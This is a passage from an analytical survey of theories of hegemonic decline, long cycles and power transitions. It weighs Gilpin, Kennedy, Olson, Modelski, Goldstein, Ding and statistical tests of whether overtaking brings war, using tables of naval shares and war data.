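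The leader can also cut its commitments. In the numerical example, after the first doubling of costs, giving up the fourth province would raise the surplus from 10 units to 16. Gilpin thought that leaders seldom do this voluntarily, because a retreat shows weakness, which leads allies to look for a new protector and rivals to press harder. He cites Pericles, who told the Athenians to refuse even Sparta's minor demands because conceding out of fear would invite larger ones. His best example of a retreat that worked is Britain's agreements with Japan, France and Russia between 1902 and 1907, which freed Britain to face Germany but did not prevent war with it.

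If neither course closes the gap, the result has usually been hegemonic war, a war among the main powers that settles who leads. Such wars draw in nearly every state in the system, and the participants observe few limits on how they fight. Gilpin lists the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV from 1667, the wars of 1792–1814 and the two world wars. Counting the world wars as one, they began 49, 125 and 122 years apart, but he attached no importance to the spacing. He thought Modelski's hundred-year cycle would remain speculative until someone identified its mechanism. After a hegemonic war, the victors rewrite the rules to suit the new distribution of power, and the process starts over.

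Gilpin found no case in which a dominant power willingly gave up its dominance to avoid a war. The transfer from Britain to the United States comes close. Britain accepted American primacy in the Caribbean in the 1890s, and the two countries never went to war over which would dominate. Germany hastened the transfer, however, and Britain might have stayed dominant for longer without two exhausting wars.

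Gilpin presented all this as a framework for thinking about history and had not tested it. Exceptions are easy to fit into it. Old societies decline unless they renew themselves, and China counts as one that kept doing so. To make this testable, Gilpin would have to specify beforehand which societies will renew themselves. He also wrote in 1981 that American dominance was under severe strain after only a few decades. Mandle's comparison with China, made more than forty years later, suggests that this judgment was premature.

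### Kennedy's overstretch and Olson's interest groups

The historian Paul Kennedy made the cost argument famous in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He used the term "imperial overstretch" for a state that takes on commitments when its share of world output is high and keeps them after the share has fallen. Military position follows economic strength after a delay, often of decades. During the delay the state looks as powerful as before, but defending its position takes a growing part of its income, and the extra spending slows its economy further. Kennedy's early example is Habsburg Spain, which fought in the Netherlands, Germany and the Mediterranean on borrowed money and repeatedly defaulted.

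Kennedy thought the United States risked the same fate. Four years after his book came out, the Soviet Union broke up. It had spent a much larger share of its output on its military than the United States had, so its collapse supports the idea that military burdens can ruin a state. But the Soviet Union was the challenger, so overstretch can remove the leader's rivals as well as the leader, and nothing in the theory implies that the leader will always run out of money first.

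In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson looked within countries for the causes of slow growth. He started from the difficulty of organising a group whose members would all benefit from a policy whether or not they helped to win it. Small groups, such as the firms in one industry, organise fairly soon, larger ones take much longer, and consumers or taxpayers as a whole may never do so. A society that stays stable for a long time therefore accumulates cartels, trade unions and professional associations that are good at protecting their members.

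Such groups have little reason to care about the damage they do. One whose members earn 1% of national income bears roughly 1% of any loss in national output, so it gains from a rule that brings its members £1 million even if the rule costs the country almost £100 million. As these groups multiply, they slow the adoption of new methods and make it harder to move workers and capital to new industries. Olson made an exception for organisations that cover a large part of the population, because they bear much of the damage themselves and so have a reason to favour growth.

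Olson's best-known evidence was the contrast after 1945 between Britain, which had kept its institutions and grew slowly, and Germany and Japan, which grew quickly after dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of their old interest groups. But Germany and Japan were also recovering from wartime ruin and adopting techniques that already existed elsewhere, which would have made them grow quickly anyway. The comparison therefore fits Olson's theory, but it can't show whether their growth came from the loss of those groups or from catch-up.

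Olson's argument implies that winning a hegemonic war may handicap the leader in the economic competition that follows. The winner keeps its old interest groups along with its institutions, while defeat can clear those groups away in the losing countries. The size of the handicap depends on how much of the losers' later growth came from this clearing, which is the hardest part of Olson's case to measure.

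### Why the winners did not take everything

None of these theories rules out unification. Power transition theory explains how one state overtakes another, and it assumes that the loser and all the other states remain separate, lower in the pyramid. A new leader that annexed the rest would break that assumption, but nothing in the mechanism would prevent the attempt.

In earlier periods, the winning state often conquered the others. Gilpin held that in every civilisation he knew of except modern Europe, one state eventually brought its neighbours under a single empire. Rome first defeated Carthage and later destroyed it, and the state of Qin had conquered the other Chinese kingdoms by 221 BCE. Gilpin's explanation is that when wealth came mostly from farming, and farming techniques hardly changed, a ruler who wanted more revenue needed more land and more peasants.

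These empires unified only the region they knew. Peoples beyond the frontier learned the empires' methods of war, and eventually some of them broke through it.

After about 1800, conquest became a less effective way to get rich. Industry and trade could raise a country's income without expanding its territory, and Britain and the United States profited from running an open world market without governing most of the countries in it. Gilpin thought the African colonies of the late nineteenth century were not especially profitable, apart from some mines. Nationalism also made occupation harder, as Napoleon discovered when he tried to live off conquered countries.

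Other states also resisted expanding powers by allying against them. The practice is old, but Gilpin argued that it became systematic only in Europe. Alliances constrained the winners too, because they had won as members of coalitions. Britain in 1815 and the United States in 1945 each had allies with large armies, and would have had to fight them to extend its dominance further.

Size was another obstacle. Distance weakens an army, and larger territories need more officials, who are harder to supervise. Gilpin draws on Mark Elvin's history of China, in which an empire's costs rise geometrically with its size while its resources rise only arithmetically. Outlying regions may also find that they would be richer on their own. Empires have countered these problems with shared religions, citizenship for local elites and payments to the provinces, but seldom permanently. Gilpin is somewhat cautious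 about the idea of a best size for states, because states of very different sizes coexist in any period, and he notes that the leading powers have grown larger as techniques changed.

Since 1945 nuclear weapons have added a different kind of obstacle, because a state that has them can inflict ruinous damage on even a much stronger invader. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it used those years to rebuild western Europe and Japan and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army was very large, so it is uncertain whether an attempt would have succeeded.

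Some modern winners therefore did not absorb the other states because they lacked the means, and others because they had little wish to. A leader that could govern distant territory cheaply, or that valued control more than trade, would face fewer of these barriers. Gilpin did not think the barriers were permanent, and wrote that the period of British and American leadership might prove "merely an interlude in the more universal pattern of unifying imperialisms".

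### Eight causes of decline

The theories in this section and the last suggest eight causes of decline. Most of them require other independent states that can overtake the leader, copy its weapons, avoid sharing its expenses or combine against it. Rising costs of control, consumption and domestic rigidity could still weaken even a state that ruled the whole world, and its provinces could grow at different rates and withdraw their consent to its rule.

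1. Unequal growth. Countries go through their fastest growth at different times, so a late starter can pass a leader that is still growing. Germany industrialised after Britain and overtook it in steel output in the 1890s.

2. Diffusion. Other states copy the leader's techniques without paying the full cost of developing them, and its advantage shrinks. The Mongols acquired Chinese methods of working metal and then used the weapons to conquer China.

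3. Rising cost of control. Each addition to a leader's territory or commitments needs more troops and administrators, and opponents become more expensive to hold off. By the late sixteenth century, as Modelski tells it in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, Portugal was straining to maintain a worldwide system of bases from a small home country.

4. Free-riding allies. The leader would defend the common order anyway, so its partners have little reason to pay their share. Through most of the Cold War, the United States spent a larger part of its income on defence than its European allies in NATO did.

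5. Consumption crowding out investment. Households and the state use up income that would otherwise maintain or expand production. In the later Roman Empire, taxes rose so high that farmers abandoned their land.

6. Domestic rigidity and succession. Established groups block changes that would cost them their privileges, and a ruler's death can set off a struggle that divides the state. Alexander the Great died in 323 BCE without an heir able to rule, and his generals fought over his empire until it had split into three main kingdoms.

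7. Counter-coalitions. States that could not resist a dominant power separately join forces against it. Napoleon controlled most of continental Europe in 1810, and by 1814 an alliance of Russia, Prussia, Austria and Britain had driven him from his throne.

8. Loss of consent. Other states stop accepting the leader's rules as legitimate, so it has to compel what they used to give freely. Athens led a voluntary league against Persia, but it turned its allies' contributions into tribute, and several of them revolted when it demanded more.

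## Lists of leading powers and tests for a regular cycle

Testing these causes against history requires a list of leading powers, and the main theorists disagree about which ones belong on it. Modelski counts five leaderships since 1500 and Wallerstein three, while Gilpin names only two modern leaders, Britain and the United States. In *Continuity and Change*, a later chapter of his 1988 book, Goldstein also counts three.

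The table compares their dates. Modelski's dates cover the "execution" phase, when the winner of a global war is strongest, and Wallerstein's cover his periods of full hegemony. Goldstein starts each era with the peace settlement that produced the new leader. Gilpin did not give exact years, but he placed the two leaderships after the wars that ended in 1815 and 1945.

| Leader | Modelski | Wallerstein | Gilpin | Goldstein |
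|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | – | – | – | Possibly, from about 1350 |
| Portugal | 1516–1540 | – | – | – |
| Netherlands | 1609–1640 | 1625–1672 | – | From 1648 |
| Britain | 1714–1740 | – | – | – |
| Britain | 1815–1850 | 1815–1873 | After 1815 | From 1815 |
| United States | 1945–1973 | 1945–1967 | After 1945 | From 1945 |

The lists agree closely after 1815 but poorly before it, and the two cases they agree on are too few to show a repeating pattern. The Dutch are a weaker third case. Three of the four authors include them, but Modelski's and Wallerstein's periods of Dutch strength overlap by only fifteen years, and Modelski's ends before Goldstein's begins. Goldstein also thought that Dutch military superiority was brief and owed much to the exhaustion of rival powers.

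### Portugal and the eighteenth century

Portugal is the most disputed entry on these lists. For the early sixteenth century, Hopkins and Wallerstein's 1979 list has the Habsburgs instead, and the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* treats France as the ruling land power in western Europe. Goldstein finds no clear leader, only a possible one in Venice, which was already in decline by 1495.

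*The War/Hegemony Debate 2* says Modelski chose Portugal because it seized the heart of the existing trading system while Spain operated on the fringes. Silverberg objects that most analysts do not consider Portugal a great power at any time in the period. In his view, it heads the list only because Modelski and Thompson leave out armies and regional fleets, a rule that also excludes the Ottoman Empire. More evidence about Portugal would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides mean different things by leadership.

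The dispute over the eighteenth century is partly about facts. Modelski thinks Britain led from 1714, when it had the strongest navy, a growing position in Asia and enough influence to keep any one power from dominating continental Europe. Wallerstein and Goldstein see a long contest with France that Britain won only in 1815. Goldstein cites the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimates that Dutch output per hour of work was still slightly higher than Britain's in 1785. That is a serious objection to Modelski's date if leadership means economic superiority, but a weaker one if it means control of the sea.

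Goldstein also selects wars by their death toll. He puts battle deaths at 2.1 million in the Thirty Years' War, 2.5 million in the wars of 1793–1815 and 21 million in the two world wars. The War of the Spanish Succession, which helped establish Modelski's first period of British leadership, killed 1.2 million, and the Seven Years' War of 1755–63 killed about a million. A rule based on deaths could hardly include the War of the Spanish Succession but exclude the Seven Years' War.

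So much freedom of choice means that quite different lists can fit the same five centuries. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* mentions a 1984 scheme by a writer named Zambell in which Spain, France, England and the United States each lead for 150 years. The scheme omits Portugal and the Netherlands, and it counts Spain and France as leaders, although Modelski classes both as failed challengers.

Even if scholars agreed on a list, it would support few conclusions. Wallerstein's three hegemonies lasted 47, 58 and 22 years, an average of 42. With only three cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average length runs from below zero to 88 years. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but these powers were neighbours or former colonies that fought, financed and copied one another. Goldstein himself judged hegemony cycles "completely inaccessible to quantitative statistical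 analysis".

Modelski and Thompson looked for more cases further back in time. Rasler and Thompson reproduce the resulting list, which starts with two periods of Sung China and continues through Genoa and Venice to Portugal. It raises the number of lead economies from five to nine. But Rasler and Thompson concede that the transitions before 1494 did not involve global wars like the later ones, so the added cases cannot test the claim that such wars decide who leads.

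### Counting warships

The strongest numerical evidence for the long cycle is Modelski and Thompson's count of warships, published in *Seapower in Global Politics* (1988). For each year from 1494, they counted the ships they thought decided control of the oceans. The types they counted changed with naval technology, from armed sailing ships to battleships and eventually heavy aircraft carriers. They calculated the leader's share of the total and treated any share above half as predominance.

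Silverberg explains that their index compares the leader only with navies that each held more than 10% of the world's warships. This can raise the leader's share a good deal. For example, if the leader has 40 ships, two rivals have 25 and 15, and many small navies have 20 between them, the leader has 40% of all the ships but 50% when the small navies are excluded.

An earlier version of the data, which Thompson published in 1984 and *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* reprints in part, gives the years in which one navy held more than half:

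| Leader | Years above half | Total before 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1502–44 | 43 |
| Netherlands | 1608–19, 1624, 1632–33, 1635–36, 1640–42 | 20 |
| Britain | 1719–23 | 5 |
| Britain | 1809–12, 1814–34, 1843, 1854–57, 1861, 1880–81, 1889–90 | 35 |
| United States | From 1944 | – |

A single navy therefore held a majority in less than a quarter of the years from 1502 to 1943. The longest period without a majority ran from 1724 to 1808, during what Modelski counts as Britain's first leadership and the years leading up to its second. Britain's average share in 1714–50 was 47%, so even at its height this leadership only just met the study's own standard.

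If dominance accumulates, later peaks should be higher than earlier ones. The last three leaderships fit this pattern. Britain had more than half of the world's warships for only five years after 1714, but according to Mandle, who takes the figures from the 1988 dataset, it had 66% in 1816 and the United States had 71.8% in 1949. However, three peaks would fall in rising order by chance one time in six, and the American peak came just after the Second World War had destroyed the German and Japanese fleets. The full series also starts with Portugal holding a majority for 43 consecutive years. The warship count therefore gives at most weak support to accumulation since 1714 and none over the whole period.

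Estimates of a country's naval share can differ by a factor of two depending on the measure. Modelski and Thompson give Britain 58% of the world's sea power in 1865, but a newer dataset by Crisher and Souva, which uses tonnage and includes more types of ship, puts it at 28.5%. In the newer dataset, Britain had 31.8% of world tonnage in 1914 and the United States had 40.8% in 2020, both after their peaks. More states have navies now than in 1914, which should if anything make a high share harder to reach. This second comparison between leaders is modest evidence that the American lead is larger than the British one was, though it still rests on two countries.

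The index is also biased towards the theory it supports. Modelski and Thompson first decided which state led between one global war and the next, and then measured that state's share. Silverberg found long stretches in which the designated leader did not have the largest fleet. He recalculated the series with the Herfindahl index, which needs no prior choice of leader because it adds up the squares of every navy's share. Its value is 0.30 when one navy has half the ships and five rivals have 10% each, and 0.10 when ten navies are equal in size.

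Silverberg thought a cut-off between 0.25 and 0.30 best matched the periods of dominance that naval historians describe. Near that level, the record breaks into irregular stretches instead of a clean succession of leaders, and the stretches change with the cut-off. Four equal navies would also score 0.25, so the index could indicate dominance where there is none.

Measures of sea power also leave out most of what conquest requires. Portugal's command of the Indian Ocean did not stop Spain from taking over Portugal in 1580. Mandle notes that Britain's victory at Trafalgar was not enough to defeat Napoleon, which also took the disaster of his Russian campaign and Wellington's advance from Portugal into France. A rising naval share could mean that the leader was better able to protect trade and move troops but no closer to ruling its rivals, because armies on land still stood in its way.

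### Britain before 1914 and the United States since 2000

Mandle compares Britain and Germany in 1885–1914 with the United States and China since 2000 on four measures, to avoid relying on ships alone. One is the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines military spending and personnel, energy use, iron and steel output, and urban and total population. The others are naval tonnage, "material military power" (the average of a country's shares of naval, air, land, and missile and nuclear forces), and military spending per soldier.

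The next table gives percentage shares of the world total at the start and end of each period. For the United States and China, the capability figures cover 2002–2016 and the material military power figures cover 2000–2022. The tonnage figures cover 2010–2020 for the United States and 2000–2020 for China.

| Measure | Britain | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capability | 21.6 to 13.8 | 11.4 to 15.8 | 15.3 to 13.3 | 15.4 to 23.1 |
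| Naval tonnage | 29.9 to 31.8 | 5.7 to 13.7 | 44.6 to 40.8 | 4.8 to 9.5 |
| Material military power | 18.4 to 20.0 | 5.7 to 12.6 | 21.3 to 19.6 | 5.5 to 7.6 |

The American lead in the two military measures is much wider than Britain's was. In 1914 Germany had 43% of Britain's tonnage and 63% of its material military power, whereas China's latest figures are 23% and 39% of the American ones. The United States also spent seven times as much per soldier as China in 2016, while Britain spent one and a half times as much as Germany in 1914.

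Britain's figures fit the long cycle poorly. The years before 1914 are Modelski's standard example of a leader in its last phase, yet Britain's naval share rose slightly and its material military power did not change significantly. Only its score on the broad capability index fell. Mandle concludes that the theory describes the rise of challengers better than the decline of leaders.

Mandle's summary also states that China is gaining faster than Germany did on every measure. The shares do not bear this out. Measured from the first year to the last, Germany gained 0.28 percentage points of world tonnage a year and China 0.24. In material military power, Germany gained 0.24 points a year and China only 0.10. China was clearly faster in the capability index, but that index gives great weight to population and has China passing the United States as early as 1995. (The yearly rates printed in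 the article are about a tenth of what its own shares imply, so they are best ignored.)

Extending the naval trends to 2040 gives China 14.2% of world tonnage and the United States 36.6%. Even at the upper limit for China, 17.1%, and the lower limit for the United States, 28.6%, China would be well short of parity. But the central forecast would put China at 39% of American tonnage, close to Germany's position in 1914, so the lack of parity gives little reason to think war is unlikely.

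The forecast assumes that past trends continue. Its data end in 2020, so they exclude China's third aircraft carrier, which displaces at least 80,000 tonnes, and the planned expansion of its fleet from 340 ships in 2022 to 400 in 2025. None of the measures includes allies, which Modelski considered essential to leadership. The American period is also shorter than the British one, about half as long in the capability index, so a decline that takes a generation may not show up yet.

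### Levy's list of general wars

Whether the intervals between leaders appear regular depends on which wars count as turning points. In *Theories of General War* (1985), the political scientist Jack Levy compared the main theorists' lists of such wars and found that they followed from different definitions. He proposed a common standard based on whether the leading power took part, how many other great powers joined and how many soldiers died relative to Europe's population.

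Ten wars since 1585 met Levy's standard. They include the Thirty Years' War, the War of the Austrian Succession and the Seven Years' War, none of which Modelski counts as a global war, and Levy counts the two world wars separately. Successive wars on Levy's list began 13 to 122 years apart, compared with 86 to 122 years on Modelski's. Much of the apparent regularity in Modelski's list therefore comes from leaving wars out.

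Modelski and Thompson leave these wars out because they are interested only in wars that produced a new period of leadership. Rasler and Thompson say they reserve the name "global war" for conflicts with this result. That definition makes the claim that global wars produce leaders true by definition. To test the claim, someone would have to identify the wars by their size or participants first and then see how often a new leader emerged.

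Levy also thought that the threat of one state dominating continental Europe, and the coalition that formed against it, explained these wars better than control of the oceans or the world economy did. His "leading power" was therefore often the would-be conqueror, such as Napoleonic France, whereas Modelski's was the sea power that organised the resistance. Goldstein thinks part of their disagreement comes from using the term differently.

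A regular cycle would be more plausible if it had a known mechanism. War-weariness is an obvious candidate, since a generation that has suffered a great war might avoid another until its children take over. Levy and T. Clifton Morgan looked for this effect among the great powers and found no evidence that one war made another less likely in the following years.

### Goldstein's test and Beck's

By the 1980s, the search for fixed periods in war data had become what Goldstein called "a self-proclaimed dead-end". He used a different method to study long economic waves of roughly fifty years, which gave him more repetitions. He divided 1495–1975 into alternating phases of expansion and stagnation, mostly using dates proposed by earlier scholars, and treated each phase as one unit whatever its length. He then checked whether prices, production and war deaths behaved differently in the two kinds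 of phase.

He found that the alternation was clearest in prices and that great-power wars tended to peak near the end of an expansion. The treaties he uses to mark these peaks run from 1529 to 1920 and are 49 years apart on average, but the gaps range from 30 to 65 years. The Second World War does not fit the pattern, because it came before the next expansion was under way.

Goldstein acknowledged two weaknesses in his method. More than half of his 55 economic series were price series, and when he reanalysed another researcher's data he often got that researcher's result. More importantly, he mostly tested rival theories of long waves against one another and did much less to test whether the waves existed.

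Beck tested that possibility in 1991 by applying spectral analysis to Goldstein's war data. He found no fifty-year cycle, though according to Silverberg he found evidence that great-power wars and later inflation were connected. Conybeare (1990), in *A random walk down the road to war*, had already used similar methods on 481 years of war and price data. He also found no cycles, but he thought the evidence for a causal link between war and prices was weak.

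Conybeare concluded that war behaves like a random walk, a series in which each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable change. Such series easily look cyclical. Suppose a navy's share of the world's warships rises by one point each year a coin lands heads and falls by one point each year it lands tails. Over a century, the share has about an even chance of spending at least 85 years on the same side of its starting level. A historian would see a long ascendancy or a long decline and would probably find causes for it, although each toss is independent and heads and tails are equally likely.

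Goldstein rejected fixed periods in his published reply to Beck and also argued that a system counts as cyclical if its causes form a loop. In his account, economic expansion pays for large wars, which then disrupt the economy and end the expansion. Silverberg answered that loops need not produce cycles. In a simple model of economic growth, investment raises output and higher output pays for more investment, but growth is steady. Goldstein's loop would need delays or limits of the right kind to produce repeated ups and downs.

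Silverberg found that longer waves contributed steadily more to the variation in the naval data, with no peak at 110 years. Each doubling of a wave's length raised its contribution about three and a half times. He also estimated how long the effects of a shock last, on a scale where 0 means they fade quickly and 1 means they never fade, as in a random walk. His estimates were about 0.9 for the naval series and about 0.3 for war deaths.

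A score of 0.9 is also a problem for recurrence, because a theory of rise and fall implies that something pulls an unusually dominant leader back towards the average. That pull appears to be very weak in the naval record, so a high share today is a good guide to the share in twenty years but a poor guide to when it will fall.

These tests are less decisive than they sound, because five centuries would contain fewer than five complete 110-year cycles and spectral analysis can easily miss a cycle whose length varies. The tests do remove the support for forecasts tied to specific dates, including Modelski's of a new contest beginning around 2026. They do not overturn the findings that naval concentration persists and that wars cluster more than chance would predict, and they may not overturn the link between war and inflation.

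Later attempts to find mathematical order in the cycles have not been much more successful. In 2003 Tessaleno Devezas and Modelski reported that the number of times a world-system process repeats falls with its length according to a power law with an exponent of −0.9991. Silverberg pointed out that the number of repetitions in a fixed span is the span divided by the length, which guarantees an exponent of −1. For example, 8,000 years contain 80 periods of 100 years and 40 periods of 200 years, regardless of what happens in them.

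### Ding's industrial revolutions

Without a regular cycle to go by, predictions about the next leader depend on what makes countries succeed. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tests the leading-sector theory, which emphasizes early monopoly profits in new industries, against another explanation. He argues that the main gains come from general-purpose technologies useful in almost every industry, such as machinery or electricity. In his account, the country that spreads them most widely through its own economy pulls ahead, even if others invented them.

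If a country gains mainly from monopoly profits, it should benefit early, while it has the new industry to itself, and its best scientists and firms should matter most. If it gains mainly from spreading the technology through its whole economy, the benefits should take decades and depend more on large numbers of competent engineers and mechanics.

Ding's first case is Britain's industrial revolution. Cotton was the fastest-growing industry and is the leading sector in Modelski and Thompson's account, but Ding attributes Britain's rise mainly to the gradual mechanisation of many trades. Britain had more people than France who could build, install and repair machines, although France had distinguished scientific institutions.

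In the decades before 1914, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes, yet the United States gained the larger lead in productivity. Ding argues that this happened because American manufacturers adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts for many kinds of products, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers.

The third case is Japan, which never overtook the United States, although many observers in the 1980s expected it to become the leading economy. By then, Japanese firms had taken large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and memory chips, so the forecast was reasonable under the monopoly explanation. But American firms and offices adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software and computer engineers, and Japan fell behind again in the 1990s.

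The Japanese case is the most useful because it counts against the leading-sector theory instead of fitting both explanations. But Japanese stock and property prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and the resulting slump would have hurt growth however widely the country used computers. The earlier cases have complications too. British cotton mills were major buyers of machinery, so the leading sector helped to spread the general technology. The United States had a much larger home market than Germany.

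If Ding is right, a leader does not necessarily lose its advantage when rivals learn its techniques, because they may need decades to train people and reorganise their industries. This could make leads last longer than a theory based on temporary monopolies suggests. It also means a monopoly on invention gives limited protection, since a country that is better at using new technology can overtake the one that invented it.

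## Does overtaking bring war? The statistical tests

Organski expected it to be dangerous for one country to overtake another, whatever the cause. His 1958 textbook supported this only with examples. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler 1980) tested the claim statistically, and political scientists have been extending and criticizing that test ever since. If overtaking usually brings a great war, each leading state's fall should come with a violent reordering of world politics. Otherwise, leadership could pass from one state to another too gradually to date.

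### The test in *The War Ledger*

Organski and Kugler compared power transition theory with two rivals. One was the balance-of-power view, in which the stronger side is the likely attacker. The other was collective security, the idea behind the League of Nations, which predicts peace when all other states oppose the aggressor.

They divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of about twenty years, because they thought changes in power took roughly that long to lead to war. Their main test covered only the "contenders", meaning the strongest state and any close to it. They measured capability by gross national product and treated two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger's product. For each pair, they recorded whether one state overtook the other and whether the two fought a major war.

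| Contenders | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, with overtaking | 5 | 5 |

Every war followed an overtaking, but half of the overtakings did not lead to war. Equality without overtaking never led to war, which is evidence against the view that parity itself is dangerous.

The result rests on twenty pairs. If the five wars had fallen among them at random, all five would have landed in the overtaking row less than 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the pairs are independent, and most of the five come from the two world wars, in which several contenders fought at once. If the five represented only two independent events, the comparison would be two wars in seven overtakings against none in ten other pairs, and both wars would fall among the overtakings by chance about 15% of the time.

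Organski and Kugler also left the United States out of the central group until the Second World War, because it stood outside the European alliances. The table therefore omits the largest overtaking of the period, when the American economy passed Britain's without a war between the two countries.

### More powers, earlier centuries and smaller regions

Later researchers looked for more cases, and *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviews several of these efforts. In 1988, Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama reanalysed the data with all the great powers included, arguing that each influences the international order, and again linked overtaking to war. This enlarged the sample but also changed the question, since Germany, for example, could overtake France without either becoming the world's leading power.

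In *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, Kim (1992) tested Organski's theory on 1648–1815, before the industrial growth that Organski thought it required. Kim built an index of capability from army size, population and sea power, and added the support a state could expect from its allies. In his model, raising the weaker side from 15% of the stronger side's strength to equality increases the probability of war from 62% to 96%, if nothing else changes.

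That is a big effect, but Kim used Modelski and Thompson's list of naval powers, partly because he lacked sea-power data for Prussia, Austria, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire. His great powers therefore exclude Prussia and Austria, whose struggle over Silesia was central to two of the period's largest wars. The sample also includes ten pairs from 1800 to 1815, and Kim warned that their decisions were not independent. He treated his significance tests as only a rough guide.

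Counting allies also weakens the connection with Organski's mechanism, because a challenger can then reach parity by signing a treaty, without having grown. States also look for allies when they expect to fight, so in some cases the approach of war may produce the parity.

Measures of satisfaction have a similar problem. Kim inferred it from alliances, assuming that a state with much the same allies as the leader is content with the leader's rules. Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner instead treated an unusually rapid military build-up as a sign that a state was committed to changing the rules. Both measures are reasonable, but a frightened state that likes the existing order may also arm quickly.

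In *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), Lemke extended the theory to local hierarchies, each with its own leading state and its own rules to dispute. He drew their boundaries by estimating how far each government could send its forces, given its strength and the terrain. Fogg reports that the theory did well in these regions, but points out that the method puts China and India in separate hierarchies because of the Himalayas, where the two countries fought a war in 1962.

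Fogg replaced the boundaries with a sliding scale of how much two states matter to each other, and tested nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001, more than 571,000 observations. He found that faster shifts in power made war more likely. Since a slow overtaking keeps two states near parity for longer, the pressure to act before the opportunity passes seems to matter more than the time spent near parity. He also found that the dissatisfied state usually did not start the war, which contradicts Organski but fits the commitment problem. With so many observations, though, even a very small effect can be statistically significant.

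### Why tests on pairs and tests on the system disagree

Tests on the whole international system have given less consistent results. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared the concentration of capability among the major powers with the amount of war between 1820 and 1965. They found that in the nineteenth century there was less war when capability was spread evenly, while in the twentieth there was less war when it was concentrated.

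Much of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic. Suppose one state has half of all capability and five others have a tenth each. Capability is highly concentrated, yet in ten of the fifteen possible pairs the two states are equal. If two of the smaller states fight, a researcher studying pairs records a war at parity, while a researcher studying the system records a war under a dominant power, and both are correct. A measure of concentration can also miss an overtaking, because it doesn't change if the states with 40% and 30% of capability exchange places.

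The amount of data differs too. Measuring every five years from 1820 to 1965 gives 29 observations, far too few to separate the effect of concentration from everything else that changed between the two centuries. Tests on pairs of states can have hundreds of thousands of observations, but most of these involve minor states that will never compete for world leadership.

The results also depend on how researchers arrange the pairs. Miles Williams's *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of a recent online book, uses data on military confrontations from 1816 to 2014. Williams found that the stronger member of a pair was more likely to start a confrontation, as balance-of-power theory predicts. But when he looked only at whether a pair had a confrontation, regardless of who started it, more equal pairs had more of them, as power transition theory predicts.

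Both findings can be true, although Williams calls them contradictory and admits he can't explain them. For example, 10 out of 100 equal pairs might have a confrontation, compared with only 5 out of 100 unequal pairs. If the stronger state started four of those five, parity would raise the risk of confrontation, but the stronger state in an unequal pair would still be more likely to start one. Balance-of-power theory would then be right about who starts confrontations, and power transition theory would be right about when they happen.

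Neither effect is large. On Williams's estimates, a state with ten times another's capability has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation with it, whereas being neighbours makes the odds about 23 times as high. He also counts many incidents far short of war as confrontations, and his model compares levels of power without testing the effect of one state overtaking another.

A more damaging objection is that parity and conflict may share an origin. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, argues that states tend to enter the international system in geographic clusters and that their relative capabilities change little afterwards. El Salvador and Honduras illustrate the problem, although the example is not Gibler's. Both emerged from the break-up of the same federation around 1840, with similar resources and an unsettled border, and they fought in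 1969. Across many such pairs, parity would correlate with conflict even if unsettled borders caused all the fighting.

Gibler used several indicators of the conditions in which states entered the system. Accounting for any one of them removed the statistical link between parity and militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no link between parity and wars in the same period. This is strong evidence against a general rule that equal states fight. It is weaker evidence about a leader and its main challenger, because Gibler's explanation depends on capabilities that barely change, while power transition theory concerns the rare cases in which they change a great deal.

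### Wars that cause overtakings

War may also cause overtaking. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found that power transitions were very rare and usually peaceful. The transitions seldom resulted from different rates of economic growth and more often resulted from war. They also found almost no period in which one state could arrange the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers, so in their view there was seldom a hegemon to overtake.

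Their findings depend heavily on how they measured power. Lebow explains in *The Past and Future of War* (2010) that they multiplied a country's total output by its population. If two countries have equal output but one has four times as many people, the larger one gets four times the score. On this ranking, Spain gives way to Russia in the early 1700s, the United States passes Russia in 1895, and China passes the United States in the 1980s. There are thus three changes at the top in about 350 years, and neither of the last two involved a war between the countries changing places. But few people in the 1980s thought China was more powerful than the United States, and Lebow himself uses contemporaries' perceptions to decide which states were dominant.

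*The War Ledger* reports that less than two decades after a major war, the losers had made up their losses and every combatant was about where it would have been without the war. Organski and Kugler called this the phoenix factor. If so, defeat delays a country's rise but doesn't change how far it rises, which is hard to reconcile with war being the main cause of transitions. Some defeats are permanent, however. Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918, and no later growth could make it a great power again.

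In the 2010 article, Lebow examined the motives of the states that started 94 wars since 1648. Each war involved at least one dominant, great or rising power and caused more than 1,000 deaths. He identified 107 motives. Standing, meaning a state's rank and honour among other states, accounted for 62, security for 19, revenge for 11, material interest for 8 and other motives for 7. Security had become more important by the twentieth century, but standing was still a motive in 17 of the 31 wars he counted in that century.

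Lebow was trying to show that standing mattered, and he assigned the motives himself from histories and documents. He says he favoured other motives in doubtful cases, and he counted the First World War under both standing and security. But his totals are inconsistent. In one passage he says dominant powers started 24 wars, and in another 21, and his figure for rising powers drops from 29 to 16.

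Lebow's finding about standing also challenges power transition theory less than he suggests. Organski's challengers want "a place to which they feel their increasing power entitles them", which is largely a demand for standing. The two disagree about whom rising powers will target, since Lebow expects them to prove themselves against weak or declining states and avoid the leader.

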